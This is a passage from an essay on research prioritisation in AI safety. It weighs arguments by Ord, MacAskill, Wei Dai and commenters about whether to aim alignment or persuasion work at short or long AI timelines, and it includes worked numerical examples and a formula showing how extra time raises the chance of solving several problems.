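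A commenter on Ord's essay argues instead for favoring work aimed at short timelines, because fewer people are working on the problem now than will be later, and work is easier to aim at a world that looks like today's. Short timelines are also riskier, and the commenter thinks most efforts achieve more where the risk is higher. They add that work designed for short timelines usually remains useful if AI takes longer, while work designed for long timelines is less useful if AI comes soon. For example, a detailed plan for testing next year's models might still help in 2035, but a school curriculum that takes eight years to introduce would be no help in 2028.

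These are good reasons to aim alignment work at short timelines, but weaker reasons to aim work on persuasion there. The commenter is most sympathetic to the counterargument that work on making the future better, beyond avoiding takeover, achieves more on longer timelines. They don't currently accept it, but say they are very uncertain.

People who agree about the value of the work under each timeline could still rank the two fields differently if their forecasts differ. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a year of alignment work is worth 4 units if superhuman AI arrives before 2029 and 2 if it arrives later, while a year of persuasion work is worth 1 unit in the first case and 4 in the second. The two are equally valuable if the chance of early arrival is 40%. At 20%, which is close to Erdil's figure, persuasion work is worth 3.4 units and alignment work 2.4. At 65%, the top of the range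 that Lifland and colleagues give for an even earlier date, alignment work is worth 3.3 units and persuasion work about 2.

MacAskill and Wei Dai also disagree about how much extra time would help. Dai thinks solving problems such as persuasion may take a pause lasting decades. In the comments on his own essay, MacAskill answers that the first extra months are the most valuable. If AI development is about to speed up dramatically, he thinks stretching the fast period from six months to a year would do at least as much good as stretching it from one decade to two, and would be much easier to achieve.

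Dai's reply is that a good future may require solving several problems at once, and he offers a formula to illustrate this. With x extra years, the chance of solving one problem is:

1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10)

The chance of solving a single problem is 50% with no extra time, 75% with one extra decade and 87.5% with two, so the first decade helps most. But if four such problems all need solving, the chance of success is this number raised to the fourth power, or about 6% with no extra time, 32% with one extra decade and 59% with two. Going from six extra months to a year then adds only about one percentage point, while going from one decade to two adds 27.

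Dai's formula assumes that the problems are independent and that failing to solve any one of them ruins everything. If a partial solution to persuasion would still save much of the future's value, MacAskill is closer to the truth. But if Dai is right, research on persuasion can't do much on a very short timeline unless it also gives people more time. Another commenter on Ord's essay similarly complains that people who research problems other than alignment almost never ask how anyone would solve them if AI came soon, and thinks the best answer is to pause AI.

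Timelines also affect what people should train for. MacAskill estimated in October 2025 that a typical member of a university group is 20 years old and needs about three years before contributing meaningfully to AI safety, which means 2028 at the earliest. A student who begins training at the end of 2026 would start contributing in late 2029. If superhuman AI researchers arrive in 2027, that student would be too late to help align them. MacAskill argues that this favours areas such as persuasion, which remain relevant after the outcome of alignment is settled and matter more when timelines are long.

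This is a good argument for a student who expects either long timelines or alignment to be solved. It doesn't help much if alignment fails in 2028, but neither would training as an alignment researcher. It also doesn't apply to people who could contribute now. An experienced alignment researcher avoids the three-year delay by staying in the field, and would lose some of the most important months by retraining.

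Projects also take time to have an effect. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact and puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at one in five, so he thinks a new book keeps about 80% of its expected value. It would keep only about half if the chance were 50%, as the commenter estimates. A year-long trial of a slanted assistant is much less at risk than a book, but on the shortest forecasts even its results could come too late. Mowshowitz warns equally against plans that assume more time than this and plans that have no fallback if AI takes longer. A trial that reports results every three months would be useful whether AI arrives early or late.
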